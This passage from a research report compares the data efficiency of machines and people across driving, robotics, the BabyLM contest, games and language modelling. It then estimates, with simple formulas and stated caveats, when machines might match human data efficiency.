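Lifetime totals matter less if both learners have already had a general education and we are comparing how much more data each needs to learn one new skill. Driving is the usual example. Patel says a teenager needs 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience.

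The LessWrong post gives mileages for checking this. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. The human figures in the table are Patel's figure, the British average for people who pass the driving test, the rough estimate for approaching an experienced driver's safety, and all the waking hours in 16 years.

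| Hours counted for the person | Ratio for Waymo | Ratio for Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 330,000 | 17 million |
| 67 | 100,000 | 5 million |
| 1,100 | 6,100 | 300,000 |
| 93,000 | 70 | 3,600 |

Patel's claim holds for Tesla but not for Waymo, whose ratio is only about 70 if we count the 16 years of childhood. Neither including nor excluding those years is quite right. Excluding them ignores that a teenager can already judge distances and guess what a pedestrian will do. But children learn little about driving in most of their waking hours, so including all of those hours makes people look less data-efficient than they are.

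The mileages are also a poor measure of how much data the companies needed. Waymo's cars could already drive when they covered those miles, and a developer may train on only a small part of what a fleet records. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Its simulator is based on Google's Genie 3 model, so under the counting rule for generated text, Genie 3's training data belongs in the total too. Part of the ratio is also due to the small size of networks that fit in a car, rather than the learning method.

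Robots provide a similar comparison. Patel says that a person can learn to operate a robot arm or a humanoid robot remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines. If the person takes ten hours and the demonstrations total a million hours, the ratio is 100,000 and still rising, since the AI systems haven't caught up. But the person already knows how to fold a shirt or open a door and only has to learn the controls.

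### The same amount of text

The BabyLM contest avoids dividing unlike totals by giving models about as much text as a child hears and testing what they have learned. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules, which allow about ten passes over the text. The organizers consider hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child. They don't limit compute directly, partly because they doubt that entrants use more of it than a child's brain does.

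*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes an entry that ranked 6th of 55 in the 100-million-word track when the paper was written. The model has 304 million parameters, and some of its attention units pass on relations between words instead of the words' own features. The table compares it with the organizers' simple baseline, a small GPT-2 model. For entity tracking, the chance score assumes five possible answers, as in the 2025 contest.

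| Test | Task | Chance | Baseline | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one | 50% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| COMPS | Know the properties of things | 50% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| Entity tracking | Follow which objects are in which box | 20% | 16.9% | 20.9% |

The model has learned a fair amount of grammar but little about the world. Its EWoK score was the highest in the track but not far above chance.

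Results from the smaller track give a rough estimate of the gain over the baseline. Trained on 10 million words, the baseline scores 65.2 per cent on BLiMP and a model by Brasoveanu and colleagues scores 72.3. The baseline reaches 74.7 when trained on 100 million words. If its score rises linearly with the logarithm of the data, it would need about 56 million words to reach 72.3, which makes the new model 5.6 times as data-efficient. However, the new model is larger. The organizers also call their baseline naive, so a well-tuned one would probably reduce this gain.

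*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent official results. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, some of the challenge's models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. Thousands of times more text therefore brings little improvement in this kind of grammar. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all the challenge's models scored below both Llama and people.

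Charpentier and colleagues summarize two studies that compare such models with children. In one, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, especially by giving too little or too much information. In the other, models learned "the" before "a", whereas children started using "a" first. Even a model that ends up with grammar similar to a child's may have learned it differently.

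Equal-data tests produce a difference in scores, not a ratio of data, but one ability allows a rough conversion. People can pick up a new task from a few examples or a short explanation, and large language models can do the same from their prompts, which researchers call in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that the contest's models couldn't do this reliably. They cite a 2022 finding that the internal mechanism in-context learning depends on develops only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, which in words is 19 to 38 times the contest's 100 million. Frank argues that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Such a child has heard only about 6 million words by age five, which would raise the ratio to between 300 and 600. These figures depend on how researchers trained models in 2022, and a model with the mechanism doesn't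 necessarily learn as flexibly as a child.

The contest doesn't quite reproduce a child's experience. Speech with or around children makes up only 28 per cent of the 2026 collection, which also includes film subtitles and simple Wikipedia articles. More realistic text might not help much, since *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which speech directed at children didn't consistently improve grammar in English, French or German. The models also lack a child's senses and conversations. Entrants have tried adding images and feedback from larger models, but according to Choshen and colleagues, no image-text entry beat the baselines and no feedback entry beat the best text-only models. There was only one image-text entry in 2025, so this is weak evidence that images don't help. Feedback also lets models benefit from text beyond the word limit, because the larger model's training text usually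 doesn't count towards it.

These scores are best read as a minimum for what machines can learn from 100 million words, because most entrants are small academic teams and progress in the main track has been uneven. In 2025 the highest score by a new entry on the language tasks was 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the previous year's winning method.

### The same performance on one task

The remaining procedure applies the ratio D′/D to machines and people. It is the cleanest comparison, but the result depends almost entirely on the task. Among Atari games, for example, the best agents beat the human tester at Breakout after a similar amount of practice, but at Frostbite they were still well behind people who had played for a seventh of the time.

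A harder game gives a much larger ratio. The LessWrong post estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of games against itself before it reached Grandmaster level. It says a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so the ratio is over 13,000. That ratio is too high, because becoming competitive is a lower standard than reaching Grandmaster. AlphaStar's designers also weren't trying to save data. Agents that were designed to save data later cut the practice needed on Atari games about 500-fold, so a newer StarCraft program might also need much less practice.

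People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token of a text, and according to the LessWrong post, models from 2022 were already better. If no amount of reading would bring a person to the models' score, the person's data requirement is infinite. Language models train for this skill, but people don't need it. A comparison based on loss would therefore favor machines, while one based on driving favors people.

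### How much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons?

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from mismatched comparisons, such as people with years of experience against networks that start from nothing, children with five senses against models that read text, and human brains against much smaller networks. It also argues that a well-prepared model learns quickly, citing the fact that a leading language model can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Measured that way, the ratio of the data a model needs to the data a person needs is close to 1.

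Patel answers that the gap remains after pretraining. A person who has been to school doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model a single skill. A student might also try a textbook exercise only once or twice, while a common reinforcement-learning method has the model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.

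Comparing the number of attempts exaggerates the difference in data. Suppose a student learns a skill from 100 problems with two attempts at each, and a model needs 10,000 problems with 1,000 attempts at each. The model has made 50,000 times as many attempts but used only 100 times as many problems. Under the counting rule for generated text, the extra attempts count mostly as compute. A hundredfold difference would still be large for two learners that have both had a general education.

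Patel and the post describe different kinds of learning. A model loses what it learned from its prompt when the session ends, unless someone stores it and supplies it again. A lasting skill usually requires further training, and Patel thinks this training is what needs so many examples. People can often keep what they learned from a few examples, so a fair test would count how many examples people and models each need to learn a lasting skill.

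In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes proposes a stricter comparison, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing program could learn to drive that way, because if one could, someone would already have used it instead of the much harder methods of Waymo and Tesla. The post's author replies that such a program might be too large for a car's computer, but agrees that some ideas are still missing. The author gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

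If that means driving around the clock, it is 17,500 hours, about 260 times the practice of a British learner but less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life. Even if the forecast proved right, it wouldn't settle the argument, because each side could choose the count that suits it. Mismatches could plausibly account for most of the lifetime ratio. They explain much less of the difference in lasting skills, where both learners start with broad knowledge. However, nobody has measured that difference against a fixed standard.

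| Procedure | Machine's data divided by the person's | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All language in a lifetime | 28,000 to 5 million; often given as 100,000 to 1 million | How much more the model knows; the person's senses and inheritance |
| Learning to drive, practice only (67 hours) | 100,000 for Waymo, 5 million for Tesla | The learner's earlier experience; the small size of networks in cars |
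| Learning to drive, with 16 years of experience | 70 for Waymo, 3,600 for Tesla | How much of a childhood, or of a fleet's mileage, is useful for learning to drive |
| Same amount of text | No overall ratio; roughly 19 to 38 for in-context learning | Senses and conversation; what better-funded developers could achieve |
| Same performance on one task | Below 1 in some Atari games, over 7 in Frostbite, over 13,000 in StarCraft II | Everything outside the task; what the person already knew |

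## Estimating when machines could match people

If the gap between machines and people were a single number that shrank by the same factor every year, a short calculation would show when it closes. A yearly gain of 2 halves the gap each year, so a gap of 8 would close in three years. In general,

years to parity = log(gap) / log(yearly gain)

The base of the logarithms doesn't matter as long as both use the same one.

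| Gap | Gain of 1.5 a year | Gain of 2 a year | Gain of 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.0 years | 10.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 22.7 years | 13.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 1 million | 34.1 years | 19.9 years | 12.6 years |

The entries are arithmetic, not forecasts. A forecast would need a gap and a yearly gain for the same task at the same level of performance, plus a reason to expect the gain to continue, and nobody has all of these for language.

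An error in the rate usually changes the estimated time more than an error in the gap. If data efficiency doubles every year, a gap ten times as large adds only 3.3 years. Lowering the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 makes every estimate 2.7 times as long. Closing the gap within ten years would take a yearly gain of 2.0 for a gap of 1,000, 2.5 for a gap of 10,000 and 4.0 for a gap of a million.

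### Compute rates, one-off gains and double counting

Published measurements of yearly progress give estimates from 8.4 to 88 years for closing a 10,000-fold gap. The lowest uses the best-known rate, a roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss. But that rate is for compute. If the saving splits evenly between network size and text, the yearly data gain is only the square root of the compute gain, which halves the logarithm in the formula and doubles the estimate to 16.8 years. Patel and Han's comparison of recipes on the same text gives a data gain of only 1.11 times a year, again with an even split, which raises the estimate to 88 years.

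Gains that happen only once cause a different mistake. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader expects language models to grow from 10 trillion parameters to a quadrillion, and thinks that suitable hardware will be widely available in three to five years. According to the corrected Chinchilla fit, making a compute-optimal network 100 times as large cuts the text it needs 5.3-fold. Spread over four years, that looks like a gain of 1.5 a year. But the gain can't continue at that pace, because growing the network without limit would add only another factor of 1.3. A one-off gain should shrink the gap once:

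years to parity = log(gap / one-off gain) / log(yearly gain)

Suppose machines need 10,000 times as much data as people, and other improvements double their data efficiency every year. Machines would then match people in 13.3 years without the larger network and 10.9 years with it. Treating the network's 1.5-fold yearly gain as permanent would shorten the estimate to about 8 years.

Double counting is easy because papers often report cumulative gains. Kim and colleagues estimate a 2.29-fold gain for strong weight decay in a network of unlimited size, and a 5.17-fold gain for an unlimited ensemble of such networks. The second figure already includes the benefits of size and weight decay. Multiplying the two figures together, and then by the 7.1-fold limit for size, gives 84, which is 16 times too high. If data efficiency doubles every year, that mistake would make the estimated date of parity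 four years too early.

Methods can also weaken each other. Mandal and colleagues train each saved copy of a network partly to imitate the previous copy. Without this step, their gain at 256 passes would fall from 12.0 to 10.8 on the same reference curve. The imitation improves each copy but makes the copies more alike, so averaging them corrects fewer errors. Its benefit in a single network therefore doesn't show how much it adds to an ensemble.

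### From 100 million tokens to trillions

The largest gains in language modelling come from small experiments. The best Slowrun result that Mandal and colleagues report matches an ordinary Nanochat model trained on about 1.3 billion tokens. Gaps of 10,000-fold or more come from models trained on many trillions of tokens. To close such a gap, a method has to save data at the performance level of those large models, and a result from training on 100 million tokens doesn't show that it can.

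Some gains disappear long before training reaches trillions of tokens. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, the benefit of artificial patterns was gone by a billion tokens. The gains from strong weight decay and ensembles might last longer, but their size at trillions of tokens is almost completely uncertain because it depends on small differences between the fitted loss floors.

The gain was smaller in a test with much more text. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary network of about 700 million parameters with one of almost the same size that runs its layers more than once. Both trained on 400 billion tokens. On 11 kinds of text, the looped network reached the ordinary network's final loss with 1.4 to 2.1 times fewer tokens. But the looped network took twice as much processor time per token, so the total processor time it needed to reach that loss ranged from 5 per cent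 less than the ordinary network's to 42 per cent more.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. At over 500 tokens per parameter, the ordinary network's loss was probably almost flat, so a small improvement in loss counts as a large saving in text. But the looped network reached the matching losses in the middle of its run. If its learning rate was still falling, a run with a shorter schedule would have needed even less text.

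The looped network's saving also can't simply be multiplied by the 12.9-fold gain from the Slowrun. Mandal and colleagues' networks already run 10 of their 30 layers five times, so the product would count looping twice.

### A mistaken forecast from the Slowrun

The Slowrun opened on 26 February 2026 with an announced gain of 2.4, and Q Labs announced a gain of 10 on 19 March. At this pace, a factor of 4.2 every three weeks, a gap of 10,000 at launch would close in mid-July 2026 and a gap of a million in mid-September.

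The forecast changes baseline midway, from modded-nanogpt to Nanochat. The next table uses Mandal and colleagues' Nanochat curve to convert all the record losses that Q Labs lists for the unlimited track into data-efficiency gains. The resulting gain for 19 March agrees with the announced tenfold gain, which suggests the same curve suits both sets of results.

| Date in 2026 | Lowest loss | Gain over Nanochat | Processor-hours |
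|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 27 February | 3.264 | 5.2 | 54 |
| 7 March | 3.126 | 8.0 | 130 |
| 19 March | 3.045 | 10.1 | 700 |
| 31 March | 3.024 | 11.0 | 1,500 |
| 23 April | 3.001 | 12.1 | 2,200 |

On a single baseline, the gain in the first three weeks was 2.6-fold instead of 4.2-fold. Progress also slowed quickly. The gain rose by 20 per cent in the five weeks after 19 March, then by only a further 6 or 7 per cent to reach 12.9 by June. The early improvement came largely from averaging more networks and training them for longer, which nobody can repeat every three weeks without using more computing power each time.

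Even the factor of 12.9 falls to about 3.2 when the baseline is four ordinary passes over the text. The corrected calculation applies the factor of 3.2 once, which reduces a gap of 10,000 to about 3,100. If data efficiency doubles every year, parity would then come after 11.6 years instead of 13.3. This assumes that the gain holds at trillions of tokens. The yearly rate has to come from other evidence, because a few months of results from one contest aren't enough to estimate it.

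### Checking an older trend

The positions below don't include a year when machines will match people in data efficiency, so later results can't test them directly. An older trend in reinforcement learning is easier to check. In 2021, Florian Dorner found that the amount of practice machines needed to reach a given score in Atari games was halving every 10 to 18 months.

At the slow end of that range, agents in 2026 should need about a tenth as much practice as in 2021. They should match EfficientZero, the best agent of 2021 on the two-hour Atari test, after 11 minutes of play. At the fast end, they should need 1/64 as much practice, or just under two minutes.

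The published scores suggest slower progress. EfficientZero's median human-normalised score was 1.09, and its successor's was 1.23 in 2024, calculated from the listed scores. No later agent seems to have done clearly better. These scores can't give the rate of progress in data efficiency, because a test fixed at two hours of play doesn't measure how much less play newer agents would need to reach the old score. But if they needed only a tenth as much, we would expect their scores after two hours to have risen much more. The fast end of the trend therefore looks very unlikely for these games, and even the slow end is doubtful.

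### A different curve or an undiscovered algorithm

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that people are on a different scaling curve from current models, mainly because even an infinitely large model would save little data compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and people.

If Patel is right, there may be no single gap to put into the formula. Two learners can need similar amounts of data to reach an easy target and very different amounts to reach a hard one. In the invented learning curves at the start of this report, the slower learner needed twice as much data to reach a loss of 3.0 and four times as much to reach 2.5. If its data efficiency doubled every year, it would catch up after one year at the first target and after two at the second.

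Patel also considers whether evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. He points out that the genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, and that people learn the equivalent of the parameters during their lives. This supports the idea that a better learning method exists, though it doesn't show how hard the method would be to find. A method that fits in a genome could be compact enough for somebody to discover suddenly.

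Byrnes expects that an undiscovered algorithm of this kind exists. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive the way a teenager does, and he lists ways in which brains differ from language models, including continual learning and the use of a learned model of the world to choose actions. He also thinks the wiring of the cortex looks nothing like the layers of a transformer. He accepts that the idea of the brain as just an enormous language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it.

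Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system on a single gaming processor. He bases this guess mostly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and less on data efficiency. Evidence that machines are closer to people in data efficiency would therefore weaken his case only a little.

A discovery would arrive as a jump, and the yearly gains before it would tell us little about its date. If the chance of finding the algorithm were the same every year, the time by which it would be as likely as not to have arrived would be

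years = log(0.5) / log(1 − yearly chance)

The median wait is 34 years if the yearly chance is 2 per cent, 13.5 years if it is 5 per cent, and 6.6 years if it is 10 per cent. These chances are invented, and there is no good way to measure the real one.

Two startups are betting on such a discovery. Core Automation is working on learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It wants to automate its own research first. The Decoder also reported that Flapping Airplanes is considering replacing gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters.

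UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes software that keeps graphics processors busier, which would save computing time, but gives no measured gain in data efficiency. The company's valuation has quadrupled in the nine months since its launch, which reflects investors' growing optimism but doesn't measure how much data its models need. Core Automation's goal of a 100-fold saving would equal 6.6 years of progress at one doubling a year, and would reduce the original million-fold gap to 10,000-fold.

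### Paying for data efficiency with compute

The LessWrong post predicts that known methods will close most of the gap, including learned models of the world, practice on stored experience, generated text, larger networks and rewards for curiosity. Agents that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari collection, including those where points are rare, but they weren't limited to two hours of play.

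Language-model developers haven't used many of these methods on a large scale. In the reinforcement learning they use after pretraining, the model makes real attempts at problems instead of planning inside a separate learned model of the world. The post therefore argues that the remaining work is mostly to combine and scale up existing methods.

The author doubts that the brain has a much better way of adjusting its connections than machines do. The brain probably can't use backpropagation, which works out how each parameter contributed to an error. But the alternatives researchers have proposed for the brain work around its slow, noisy signals, a limitation that computer chips don't have. These alternatives also haven't matched backpropagation on large models.

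The weak point is how much compute the gains in data efficiency require. Between late February and late April, the Slowrun's processor time grew about 350-fold, while its gain over Nanochat grew 3.1-fold. If that relationship held, another tenfold gain would take roughly 140,000 times as much processor time. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute available for training grows about fourfold a year. Under the same relationship, data efficiency would then improve about 1.3-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold gap would take about 34 years to close.

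This calculation attributes to compute the gains from design changes made in the same weeks, so compute alone would have achieved less. It also extrapolates results at 100 million tokens far beyond the experiment. On the other hand, new methods can reduce the compute needed. Mandal and colleagues' method took only about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256. The case for known methods depends on whether such improvements continue, and one of the post's examples, training on artificial patterns, has since looked weaker in a fair comparison.

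### AI systems that do the research

Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research and greatly speed it up. It thinks AI will then probably match or exceed human data efficiency, which people prove is possible. Forethought also argues that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both games. A company could therefore develop algorithms on digital tasks, test them on very different tasks and keep those that transfer.

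The forecast allows for four routes: better training from scratch, learning from material in the prompt, generated data and a new approach. Forethought is unsure about the first because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training language models has improved. The forecast counts only the real-world data a system needs to learn a job. A model that first read trillions of tokens could therefore reach human level by this standard and still be far less data-efficient than a person when all the language each has taken in is counted.

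Under this view, the yearly gain rises when AI systems take over the research. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is a factor of 10,000 and the gain is a factor of 1.5 a year, so parity would take 22.7 years without a takeover. If AI systems take over after 5 years and then do ten years' worth of research every year, the remaining 17.7 years of progress take 1.8 years, and parity comes after 6.8 years. If they take over after 10 years, parity comes after 11.3 years. If they take over after 5 years but the starting gain is only 1.11 a year, parity comes after 13.3 years. The date depends heavily on when AI systems can do the research, but a poor estimate of the gain can still move it by years.

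Forethought recognizes that poor data efficiency could slow this process. Today's models can explain and use the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. An AI system that invents a new technique has no such material to learn from, so it might be worse at using its own invention than at using older methods. It could generate examples or improve its learning methods, but both take time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the period of rapid research.

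### Less than parity

Machines could be useful for many jobs long before they match people in data efficiency. Patel notes that a company can train a model once and use what it learned in billions of sessions, so it can afford very inefficient training. According to the LessWrong post, even a permanent 100-fold gap wouldn't prevent rapid automation.

Forethought gives an example of how quickly companies could collect the data. If 1,000 people recorded their work on the same job for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. If a person takes three years to learn the job, the recordings would be enough for a system that needs 100 times as much experience as a person, but far too few for one that needs 10,000 times as much. If data efficiency doubles every year, reducing the gap from 10,000 to 100 takes 6.6 years, half the time needed to reach parity.

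This works best for common tasks that change little. Patel says that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Recording a thousand people doesn't help much if each faces a different problem, and a system that needs 100 times as many examples as a person may never get enough examples of any one problem.
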